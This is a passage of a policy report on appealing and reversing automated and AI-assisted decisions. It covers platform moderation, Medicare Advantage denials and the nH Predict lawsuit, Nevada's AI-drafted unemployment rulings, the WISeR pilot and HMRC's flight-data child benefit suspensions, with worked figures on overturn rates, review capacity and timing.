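Platforms do not always carry out a decision, even after a full review. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that were carried out. Platforms did comply in other cases. A Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension in March 2025, TikTok supplied the post that May, and the centre found that it was not hate speech. The centre recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike, and TikTok later confirmed that it had done both.

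Press reports can blur these differences further. MyJoyOnline reports that TikTok did not take down 83% of potential hate speech. In fact, the centre reviewed disputes about posts TikTok had left up and disagreed with TikTok in 83% of them. People bring disputes about posts they think a platform got wrong, so this figure is likely to be much higher than the share of all hate speech that TikTok leaves up.

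### When to tell the police

A ban does not stop someone from carrying out a threat, and may just move them to another platform. The man who threatened the journalist kept posting elsewhere, to a smaller audience. Meta told the Oversight Board that its only reason for not referring him to the police was that she had already reported him by the time it reviewed the threats. That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows that the review came late.

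OpenAI faced a similar decision over a ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company's automated tools had flagged messages about gun violence, and that employees had discussed whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it did not see a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

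After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria for contacting the police and would have reported the account under the new ones. It also disclosed that the user had opened a second account after the ban. Unlike the threats on Instagram, this case reached people with expertise and authority months before the shooting, but they did not report it to the police because it did not meet the company's threshold. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

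Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and Meta sent it over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, about 28,000 a day. According to published reports cited by CBS News, an investigator testified in a case against Meta that its AI was flooding investigators with false claims. Each false report can send police to an innocent person's home and delay the search for a real abuser.

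A person should check a threat before it goes to the police, unless even a short delay could lead to a death. The referral needs to include the original messages, whatever the platform knows about the user's location and plans, and a clear statement of whether software or a person judged the threat credible. Without that last detail, a police officer may assume that a specialist has assessed a report that nobody has read.

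### Fast for the victim, fair to the accused

Someone facing a death threat needs the platform to act within hours, but a person wrongly accused of making one needs time to explain. These needs conflict much less if the platform first restricts the account temporarily and decides on a permanent ban after human review. Skeadas and colleagues recommend considering temporary restrictions during review for this reason.

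The two stages need different levels of certainty. If p is the chance that the accusation is true, acting does more good than harm when:

**p > harm to an innocent user / (harm to an innocent user + harm prevented if the accusation is true)**

Suppose a two-day restriction does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user, and leaving a real threat online for those two days does 19. The platform should restrict the account if the chance that it is a real threat is above 5%. A permanent ban might do 30 units of harm to an innocent user and prevent only 10 more than the restriction already has. The platform should then ban the account only if that chance is above 75%. These numbers are invented and people will disagree about them, but a platform that uses one threshold for both steps will either act too late for victims or ban too many innocent people.

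The bullseye pictures would have met the lower standard as soon as anyone looked at them. Meta could have hidden them and made the account read-only that day, and the journalist would not have needed to complain twice. Meta could then have taken longer to examine the man's history and hear his side.

Opponents could abuse temporary restrictions by reporting a protest group just before a march, when two days of silence would do much more harm than usual. The platform should therefore restrict an account only if something in the reported post looks like a threat, however many reports arrive. The owner should keep access to messages, photos and the appeal form throughout. If no one has reviewed the case after two days, the platform can let the owner post again but keep the disputed post hidden.

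The Oversight Board proposes dedicated channels for journalists, human rights defenders and others at high risk, which would have helped here. But a woman whose former partner threatens her may have no professional status and no contacts at Meta. A queue that prioritizes any specific threat against an identifiable person would protect her as well.

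## Running an appeal route that people can use

Many of the Instagram users who regained their accounts needed a reporter's help. A good appeal route lets people without such help file an appeal, have the decision properly reviewed and get an answer they can challenge. The best figures on how such routes perform come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public insurance programme for older people. Its insurers usually require prior authorisation for expensive care, meaning they must approve it before treatment.

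Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 (7.7%), according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. The figures do not show how many denials involved AI.

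The newest overturn rate looks lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six of the largest insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. This is weak evidence that appeals have become harder to win, because KFF weighted these results by membership. An insurer that receives few appeals can affect the average as much as one that receives many.

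### Getting in

Most people never start an appeal. In a 2023 survey cited in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year filed a formal appeal. 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

Some people are right not to appeal, such as those whose insurer rejected a second copy of the same bill. In marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), a quarter of the reasons for denying claims were administrative, a category that includes duplicate bills. Only 5% concerned whether the treatment was necessary. Other people have a strong case but are too ill to pursue it, or fear running up a large bill while they wait.

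Help can determine whether an appeal succeeds. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm gives two examples. When the insurer refused Darlene Buckner rehabilitation after heart surgery, a hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. Another patient's wife disputed a denial by phone and the insurer eventually agreed to pay, but she is a doctor, and most patients do not have one in the family.

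An organisation should therefore let relatives, doctors and advisers appeal with the person's consent, and accept appeals by telephone as well as in writing. It can enclose an appeal form with each refusal letter, with the case number and the data it used already filled in. The deadline should allow for slow post and illness.

### Boxes, free text and new evidence

A form with fixed options is quick to complete and easy to sort. The tenant whose back pay pushed her over the income limit could tick "a figure is wrong" and attach a payslip. But designers cannot foresee every mistake, and a person whose problem is not listed may give up or tick something misleading. Free text solves this but takes longer to read and favours people who write well. It seems best to use a few options to direct the appeal to the right reviewer, followed by an open box that the reviewer must read.

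The organisation should also accept new evidence, because a missing document is one of the most common innocent explanations for a wrong refusal. The form should list the documents already on file, so that people know what to add and don't waste time sending the same papers again. In 2022 federal inspectors found that Medicare Advantage insurers had sometimes asked for more documents even though those already on file proved the need for treatment, according to Ropes & Gray's *Medicare Advantage Regulatory Scrutiny Keeps Pace with Growth* (2022).

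### Who looks again, and at what

An appeal can go back to the team that made the decision or to a separate unit. The original team knows the rules and can correct an obvious error in minutes, but its members may be reluctant to admit a mistake and probably still have the same targets as when they made the decision. A separate unit is slower and costs more. A sensible compromise is to give the original team a few days to reverse obvious errors, then pass all other appeals to the separate unit automatically.

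The reviewer can either make a fresh decision or check the first one for errors. A check is quicker and suits a higher court, which mainly needs to make sure others applied the law properly. It works badly as the first stage of an appeal against an automated decision. If software refused a request because of a score, there may be no reasoning to check. If a patient's doctor then sends a better letter, a reviewer who only asks whether the first decision was reasonable given the original documents could uphold it even though the patient qualifies.

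A reviewer making a fresh decision needs the whole file, including the data behind the software's output. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth's staff rarely shared nH Predict's reports with patients or their doctors, and refused requests for them on the grounds that the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. Without such a report, an outside reviewer can still judge whether someone needs more nursing care, but cannot tell whether the algorithm keeps making the same mistake.

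### AI that sorts appeals or drafts rulings

Software can help an appeals team by moving urgent cases to the front of the queue or grouping appeals that concern the same fault. Software that predicts which appeals deserve attention is riskier, because it learns from past decisions. Michelle Mello, who co-authored a Stanford study of AI in health insurance, told KFF Health News that AI trained on a bad human system could replicate it or make it worse. An organisation can limit the harm by letting software reorder appeals but never close them, and by setting a maximum wait.

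Nevada has gone further by using AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. Ground News' *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes how a Google tool reads the hearing materials and the state's laws and recommends a ruling, which two state employees verify and an official called a referee signs. The state expects this to take five minutes instead of up to several hours. The August 2024 contract required a 90% success rate, but errors in tests on old appeals delayed the launch.

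In an account published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, Nevada says that referees using its AI tool for unemployment appeals "retain complete decision-making authority" and that response times fall by up to 75%. The state was still preparing to launch the tool in March 2026 (Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical*, 2026), so the claimed time savings probably came from tests.

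Faster rulings would help people who are waiting for money, but five minutes is not enough to check a draft against the evidence, because an hour's hearing produces a transcript of perhaps 9,000 words. A referee who conducted the hearing may remember enough to spot a mistake, but the other two employees would have to trust the draft or take longer.

Suppose the 90% target means that 100 of every 1,000 drafts reach the wrong result. If each of the three people independently caught half of the errors that reached them, about 12 wrong rulings would remain. But all three read the same draft, and if they tended to miss the same errors, close to 50 could remain.

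An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, objects that claimants might not know that AI wrote their ruling and cannot opt out. Someone who appeals to get a person's judgement should at least know that AI wrote the ruling. Australian federal guidance would require this disclosure. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* tells agencies to notify people when AI materially influenced a decision with significant effects on them, including when it made a recommendation to a human decision-maker.

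### The answer and the next stage

People who lose an appeal need to know why their evidence did not change the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority gives reasons they can understand. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to give a specific reason for each prior authorisation denial, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*.

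A specific reason for rejecting an appeal can still fail to address the evidence against the decision. UnitedHealth rejected an appeal by Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, on the grounds that he fed himself and needed little help with washing. His physiotherapist had noted "Paralysis/Weakness", according to the complaint. A useful reply would have explained why the insurer thought he could go home despite those notes, and told him where he could appeal next and by what deadline.

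Medicare Advantage has an unusual rule that automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal of a prior authorisation request on appeal. In ACA marketplace plans, patients have to ask for an outside review, and they did so for only about 4% of the refusals that insurers upheld in 2024. Automatic referral does not depend on people knowing their rights or having the energy for a second appeal.

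Automatic outside review may also make an insurer's separate appeals unit more careful, because the unit knows that someone outside will read the cases it rejects. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid (public insurance mainly for people on low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. KFF reports that federal inspectors think automatic outside review could partly explain the gap. The patients and treatments also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that outside review causes it.

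Patients whose insurer ends their nursing care early appeal instead to an independent contractor called a Quality Improvement Organization, which also hears the second appeal. After that they can go to a judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. Having the same organisation hear both appeals costs little, but it makes the second appeal less independent.

A person who wins an appeal may soon be denied again. Glennette Kell, who was in a nursing home with her leg immobilised, successfully appealed when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her stay in September 2023. The complaint says the insurer had issued a new denial for the following period the day before she won. She lost her appeal against a further denial in October, and the organisation that rejected it confirmed its decision two weeks later. UnitedHealth denies having a policy of issuing new denials after successful appeals. An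 appeal route could prevent this by requiring the organisation that lost the appeal to produce evidence that the person's condition has changed before it refuses the same thing again.

People need access to both tribunals and ombudsmen, because these outside bodies have different powers. A tribunal can usually replace or cancel a decision, but it mostly deals with one person at a time. An ombudsman can investigate a whole system, but usually only recommends changes. Australia's aged care department, for example, merely "noted" the main recommendation it received. The Digital Transformation Agency advises each agency to have someone who can answer either body's questions about what the AI did.

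### More appeals with the same staff

Making appeals easier will bring in weak cases as well as strong ones. AI tools that help patients and doctors write appeals may increase the number of appeals anyway. If an organisation refuses 3,000 people a month, 10% of them appeal, and each appeal takes 40 minutes, it needs 200 hours of review a month. That is a little under two reviewers working 120 hours a month each. If appeals tripled to 900, the organisation would need five reviewers.

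Many appeals need less than 40 minutes. If half of the 900 depend on one figure or document that staff can check in ten minutes, the total falls from 600 hours to 375, which a little over three reviewers can manage. The organisation can reduce it further by fixing whatever most often leads to successful appeals. For example, a council could prevent appeals about back pay by changing its software to ignore it.

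The extra work can be worthwhile even if most of the new appeals fail. If each appeal takes 40 minutes of staff time and one in five succeeds, the organisation spends three hours and 20 minutes on each refusal it corrects. That is a good use of time if the person would otherwise lose their rent money or nursing care, but perhaps not for a £10 discount. It therefore makes sense to spend the most on helping people appeal where a wrong refusal does the most harm.

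### What an overturn rate proves

In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials. Insurers overturned 93 of those and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885.

People usually appeal when they or their doctors think they have a good case, so the 885 unappealed denials probably include a smaller share of mistakes than the appealed ones. The results depend heavily on how much smaller that share is. For simplicity, the table counts all 93 overturned denials as wrong and the 22 upheld ones as right.

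| Assumed share wrong among the 885 | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 100% |
| 5% | 137 | 68% |
| 20% | 270 | 34% |
| 80.7%, the same as on appeal | 807 | 12% |

All four rows are consistent with an overturn rate of 80.7%, so readers cannot tell from that rate whether appeals correct nearly all of the wrong denials or hardly any.

A random sample of denials can help estimate how many wrong ones appeals miss. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) randomly sampled 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and had experts check them. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, whereas more than 80% of the denials appealed that year were overturned. Only 7.5% of that year's denials were appealed, so appeals changed about 6% of all denials. Even if all of those were wrong, about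 half of the wrong denials would have gone uncorrected. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and covered only 15 large insurers.

An overturned denial was not necessarily a mistake when the insurer made it. The doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, or the insurer may have given in for tactical reasons. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing before the independent reviewer lowers a plan's official star rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to concede them. That would make the overturn rate a poor guide to how many denials were wrong, but it would hardly excuse the insurer for refusing care when it was not prepared to defend the refusal.

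Comparing overturn rates between types of care can also mislead. The first three rows below use federal inspectors' data for June 2024, including overturn rates from HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The last row covers all services in 2024.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All requests denied, then approved on appeal |
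|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 8.4% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 7.2% |
| Nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2.1% |
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 0.7% |

Refusals of nursing facility care have by far the highest overturn rate, but patients who asked for a long-term hospital were four times as likely as those who asked for a nursing facility to get a refusal that the insurer later reversed. The overturn rate is also highest where the fewest people appealed. This could be because mainly people with strong cases appeal, but that can't fully explain it, since CVS Health had the highest appeal rate of any large insurer in 2024 (19.9%) and an overturn rate above 90%.

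An organisation can make its overturn rate much more informative by recording why it reversed each decision. Three categories would be enough: the decision was wrong on the original evidence, new evidence changed the result, or the organisation conceded without reviewing the case. A high number in the first category points to bad decisions, and a high number in the second suggests people do not know what evidence to send.

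### The nH Predict lawsuit and the "90% error rate"

UnitedHealth paid for Gene Lokken's nursing home care from 1 to 20 July 2022 and then stopped. His appeals failed, and the complaint says his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit over nH Predict, the algorithm that estimates how long patients need to stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of patients would appeal.

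Neither number is good evidence about UnitedHealth's Medicare patients. The 0.2% in the complaint comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers a different kind of insurance. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage is more than 50 times as high. Most of the marketplace appeals also failed, with insurers upholding 59% of the appealed denials.

The plaintiffs believe that insurers or judges reverse 90% of denials on appeal. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim that they think is true but cannot yet prove directly. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the "90% error rate" in viral posts to this allegation.

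Later data suggest the plaintiffs may have been too cautious about appeals. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers overturned 97% of the appealed nursing facility denials issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. HHS OIG concluded that some patients of the insurers it studied had initially gone without care they needed. These findings raise serious concerns about naviHealth's initial decisions.

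But the reversal rate on appeal still does not show how often the algorithm was wrong. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled. If people appealed 18% of its denials, the rate across all the insurers, then 1,000 requests would produce 140 denials, about 25 appeals and 24 reversals. Even if all 140 denials were wrong, that would be 14% of its decisions on requests. For 90% of its denials to be wrong, nearly all of the 115 or so that nobody appealed would have to be wrong too. These figures also concern admission to a nursing facility, whereas Lokken and several other plaintiffs lost cover during their stay, and HHS OIG's summary does not show what part nH Predict played. To find the algorithm's error rate, someone would have to compare a random sample of its predictions, including those that led to approvals, with the care patients needed.

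The lawsuit may bring out better evidence. In February 2025 the judge let the breach of contract claims continue, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the allegations about the 90% and 0.2% figures and noted that the court had dismissed most of the original claims.

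The judge has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other patients. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Three of the five patients in the lawsuit who were alive when their lawyers filed the amended complaint in April 2024 have since died.

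## Reversing a decision before the harm is done

If the families suing UnitedHealth win, a court can award them money, but it cannot give the patients who have died the nursing care they asked for. A correct reversal comes in time only if:

**time to learn of the decision + time to appeal + time to review + time to carry out the reversal < time until the harm becomes permanent**

Organisations tend to set a target only for the review. They can often also estimate when the harm will occur, because a council knows when rent is due and an employer knows when it plans to fill a job.

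| Harm | When it becomes hard to undo | What a late reversal can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed treatment | Within hours in an emergency, or weeks if an illness is getting worse | Pay for later treatment, which may work less well |
| Lost rent money | When the landlord lets the home to someone else | Repay the money, but not return the home |
| A filled job | When another candidate accepts | Offer the next vacancy |
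| Deleted data | When the last backup expires | Nothing |
| A false accusation | When other organisations act on it | Correct the record and tell them |

### A home lost on day 14

In a hypothetical example, a council pays £180 a week towards a man's hostel room. Its software wrongly matches him to another man of the same name who has moved away, and stops the payments. The hostel ends a resident's stay after two missed payments.

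| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software stops the payments and the council posts a letter |
| 3 | The man gets the letter and appeals the same day |
| 7 | The hostel misses its first payment |
| 14 | It misses a second payment and lets the room to someone else |
| 33 | After a 30-day review, an officer upholds the appeal |
| 38 | The missing money arrives |

The officer met the deadline and made the right decision, but the man had lost his home almost three weeks earlier. The next table shows the effect of four changes, each made separately.

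| Single change | When money reaches the hostel | Does he keep the room? |
|---|---|---|
| The council sends a text message on day 0, and he appeals that day | Day 35 | No |
| The review takes 15 days | Day 23 | No |
| An urgent review takes seven days | Day 15 | No |
| Payments continue until the review ends | Days 7 and 14, as usual | Yes |

The urgent review fails by one day because the council takes five days to send money. Paying on the day of the decision would fix that, but somebody would still have to recognise on day 3 that the case was urgent. If payments continue, the man keeps his room even if nobody at the council knows about the hostel's rule.

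### Act first or wait

Acting first and reviewing later is sometimes right, because waiting can also do permanent harm. A bank that lets a fraudulent transfer go through may never recover the money, and a platform that leaves a death threat online for a month may be too late to protect anyone.

A council might also worry that people will appeal only to keep their payments. In the hostel example, someone who really had moved away could gain four payments, or £720, by contesting a correct decision. The council can limit this by reviewing quickly and reclaiming the money from anyone who lied.

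The argument for waiting is that the organisation can usually absorb a mistake more easily than the person affected. The £720, a small loss for the council, is a month's rent for the man. Waiting also gives the council a reason to finish the review, since it must keep paying him until then. If it stopped paying before the review, it would save money for every day the review was late.

The delay should start when the council sends the letter, not when the person appeals. Otherwise it won't help someone who is in hospital when the letter arrives.

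Partial measures can reduce the harm on both sides:

- A benefits office can pay a reduced amount during the review. This works for someone with savings or other income, but half the rent may not keep a room.
- A platform can make an account read-only instead of disabling it.
- An insurer can provisionally approve the first of several treatments and review the case before the second.
- An employer can wait a few days before making an offer, so that rejected applicants have time to point out a mistake.
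- A company can hide data it plans to delete, and erase it only after the deadline for appeals.

### The child benefit suspensions

HMRC suspended child benefit for the families it had flagged using flight data, then gave them a month to send evidence. It told the National Audit Office that this was its normal approach in similar small exercises, and that the law allowed it to act where eligibility was in question. In its 2024 pilot, 61% of the families it investigated were ineligible, which seemed to support the policy.

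HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that in the 2025 rollout, by contrast, about 14,400 of the 23,800 families were eligible, 9,300 (39%) were not, and around 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly out of the UK and return across the Irish land border, so the flight data made them look as if they had never come back.

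HMRC cannot give an average time for restoring payments, but the monthly figures that Marks published give some idea of the wait.

| By the end of | Families confirmed as eligible | Share of the eventual 14,400 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 17% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 75% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 89% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 95% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 100% |

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, so the roughly 1,600 families it confirmed as eligible after December had waited at least two months. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children goes without about £390 over two months. HMRC backdated the payments, so these families eventually got the benefit, but that doesn't undo a missed bill or the cost of borrowing.

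A month's notice before suspending payments would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved. The average family on child benefit has 1.7 children and receives about £171 a month at 2026–27 rates. If the families in the exercise were typical, paying the 9,300 ineligible ones for another month would have cost about £1.6 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. Suspending payments to all 14,400 eligible families for a month would withhold about £2.5 million that they were entitled to.

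Since March 2026, HMRC has instead given families at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, and a further month before it makes a final decision if they do not reply. It also asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and accepts documents online. A family that never receives the letters can still lose its money, although HMRC made follow-up calls and sent texts during the first months of the new process.

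By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. The final share could be quite different. In the first rollout, ineligible cases took longer to settle, so their share of closed cases rose from 8% by December to 41% by February. Even so, the early results suggest that HMRC can find ineligible claims without first stopping everyone's money.

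### Waiting for treatment under WISeR

Delaying a decision's effect protects people who could lose something they already have, such as a benefit or an account, but it doesn't help people asking for something new, because they go without it during the review. Patients are in this position under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot in traditional Medicare, the part of Medicare that the US government runs directly.

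WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 kinds of treatment that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies review requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs WISeR, pays them a share of the savings.

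The government's main safeguard is clinician review. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, software alone cannot refuse a request, and a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Companies should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewer. CMS audits the decisions and can cut a company's pay for wrong refusals.

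Patients and doctors can formally appeal only after treatment, once Medicare has denied the claim. A doctor can skip the request and treat the patient straight away, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. This can leave the patient with the bill, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* points out, so a patient who cannot risk that has to wait.

Early approval rates were low. In Washington, one company approved 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March, according to an advocacy group's report described by HEALTH CARE un-covered. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded on the first try. Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 92% of requests in 2024, but they review many kinds of care, whereas CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it suspected overuse. A low approval rate could therefore mean that reviewers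 are refusing needed care or stopping waste, or that doctors are leaving out documents.

The evidence of delay is stronger, because some of it comes from CMS. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies during the first three months. On 6 February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Later that month CMS learned that Zyter, the company for Arizona, had not sent doctors or patients any decision letters. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews, but even if that is right, patients could not use an approval until Zyter sent the letter.

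The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers in April, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. It also cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals lose income from it, so both have reasons to stress the worst cases. But the figures fit the backlogs in CMS's letters.

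KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. WISeR refused him an injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, over seven weeks after his first request. By then he had been unable to drive or leave the house, and had cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. The injection still worked and he can walk again. The report also describes a New Jersey patient whose approval arrived after the patient had already gone to hospital for more expensive care.

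Clinician review does little about this problem because it addresses whether a refusal is right, not how long the patient waits. It may not reliably prevent wrong refusals either. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* warn that busy clinicians will often defer to the AI.

CMS pays a company for a refusal only if nobody overturns it on resubmission or appeal, which discourages refusals that a doctor is likely to contest. But if a patient gives up while waiting, a mistaken refusal stands, and CMS can still pay the company for it unless an audit finds the error.

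CMS expected little harm. In its Federal Register notice of the pilot (2025), it cited an earlier scheme in which prior authorisation for routine ambulance trips had not led to more emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Those measures would not capture most of what happened to Edgerly, who spent weeks at home in pain.

Patients are getting less of the treatment in question. A study in the Journal of the American Medical Association compared the six states with the rest of the country from January to June 2026. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other WISeR treatments by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the missing care. Some of it may also have only been postponed, since patients still waiting in June would count as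 untreated.

CMS could reduce the harm from delay by setting different rules for different procedures. Fusing bones in the neck is permanent, so it makes sense to finish the review before the surgery. A steroid injection is much less drastic, and CMS could provisionally approve one for a patient like Edgerly, who had received them before, if the company missed its three-day deadline.

The pilot already exempts some doctors from review. Providers in Washington whose requests succeeded at least 80% of the time got a one-year exemption from June, according to *WISeR Model* (2026), a notice from Virtix Health, the company that reviews requests there. Their patients avoid the wait, but a doctor whose requests the company often wrongly refuses will not qualify.

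Congress may end the pilot before any of this changes. The temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026, and in June a House committee approved a bill that would cut off its money.

### What to store so that a decision can be undone

An organisation can restore a payment without knowing why it stopped. To prevent the same mistake next week, and to find everyone who received the wrong result, it needs a record from the day of the decision. The council might keep this one for the hostel resident:

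| What to store | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood that day | His name and date of birth, and the other man's change of address |
| System version and settings | Version 4.2, which accepts a matching name without a matching date of birth |
| Output | "Moved away" |
| Who approved it, and what they saw | A benefits officer, who saw the output but neither date of birth |
| Where the result went | The payments system, the fraud list, the council tax office, the hostel and the supplier's training data |
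| Dates | Payments stopped on day 0 and resumed on day 38 |

The inputs have to be saved as a copy, because the live records will change. If the other man's address is corrected before the review, a reviewer who looks only at the current data will not understand what went wrong.

Settings matter as much as the software version. In the child benefit pilot, the Home Office looked for absences over the previous 12 months. In the rollout it looked back five years, and HMRC noticed the change only after it had begun suspending payments. The National Audit Office found that the longer period made HMRC more likely to investigate a parent over an absence from before the child was born. A log of the settings used for each match would have made the change easy to spot.

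Gaps in HMRC's records also made the damage hard to measure. For example, HMRC could not easily find out how many families had received its longest form, which had 73 questions.

The ICO's draft guidance recommends that organisations use systems with an audit trail of the key points in a decision, and keep a record of how a person reviewed it. An organisation also needs a list of everyone who received the result, because otherwise it cannot correct their copies. The draft guidance does not include this list in the audit trail.

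The organisation needs to keep these records for as long as someone might challenge the decision. The lawsuit over Gene Lokken's nursing care, for example, may not reach trial until more than five years after UnitedHealth stopped paying for it. Keeping personal data for years is also risky, so the organisation should restrict access and set a date for deleting it.

### Undoing the decision everywhere

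The first step is to restore what the person lost. The council should send the hostel resident's money the same day, outside the normal payment run if necessary, and ask the hostel whether it has another room. A platform should restore the account and remove the strike or flag that led to the ban.

The council should then separate the two men's files and note that the match was wrong before the software runs again. It should keep the original output in the decision record, marked as an error, so that an auditor can see what happened.

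Sometimes the source data is accurate but the software's inference from it is wrong. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family flagged by HMRC never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The booking was real, so the Home Office may have no false entry to correct. HMRC needs its own note that the family did not leave. The note will matter more if HMRC searches a longer period, as it is considering, although Marks says any such change would include steps to avoid investigating the same people twice for the same reason.

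The organisation then has to tell everyone who received the wrong result. EU and UK data protection law generally requires this when an organisation corrects personal data, unless it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The council should identify the man, state which result was wrong and when it was sent, and ask each recipient to confirm that it has reversed anything it did because of it. The council tax office, for example, may have opened an account for the next occupant of his room. The council should also ask recipients whether they passed the result on, and to whom.

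Staff who see a name on a fraud list may treat that person's next honest mistake as a second offence, so the council should remove the man's entry completely from the list that staff use. If the council only changed the entry to "investigated, no fraud found", staff would still see that somebody once suspected him.

Training data is harder to correct because a model may already have learned from the error. The supplier can fix the label or remove the case before it next trains the model, but the model in use will not change until then. One wrong case among thousands probably makes little difference, though a systematic error can matter. If someone trained a model on HMRC's 2025 suspensions as examples of families who had left the UK, about 60% of the examples would be wrong. Even HMRC's decisions from February 2026 would include some errors, because successful challenges reduced the number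 of families it considered ineligible from 9,600 to 9,300 by July. It is therefore better to wait until the time for appeals has passed before training on outcomes, and to link each training example to its case so that later corrections can also be made in the training data.

The last step is to compensate people for losses that remain after their money is restored. In the hostel case, these might include the cost of temporary accommodation, lost belongings and the higher rent on a new room. HMRC invited families to ask for reimbursement for losses caused by a wrongful suspension, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, an average of about £63.

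HMRC pointed to these low payments when the National Audit Office asked about the effect on families, but the payments are weak evidence that few families suffered a loss. Only about one in 280 eligible families received anything. To be paid, a family had to know about the offer, ask for the money and show financial loss or distress, just after proving that they still lived in the country. An organisation that already knows whose payments it wrongly stopped, and for how long, could offer a small fixed sum without requiring a claim and ask for evidence only from people who lost more.

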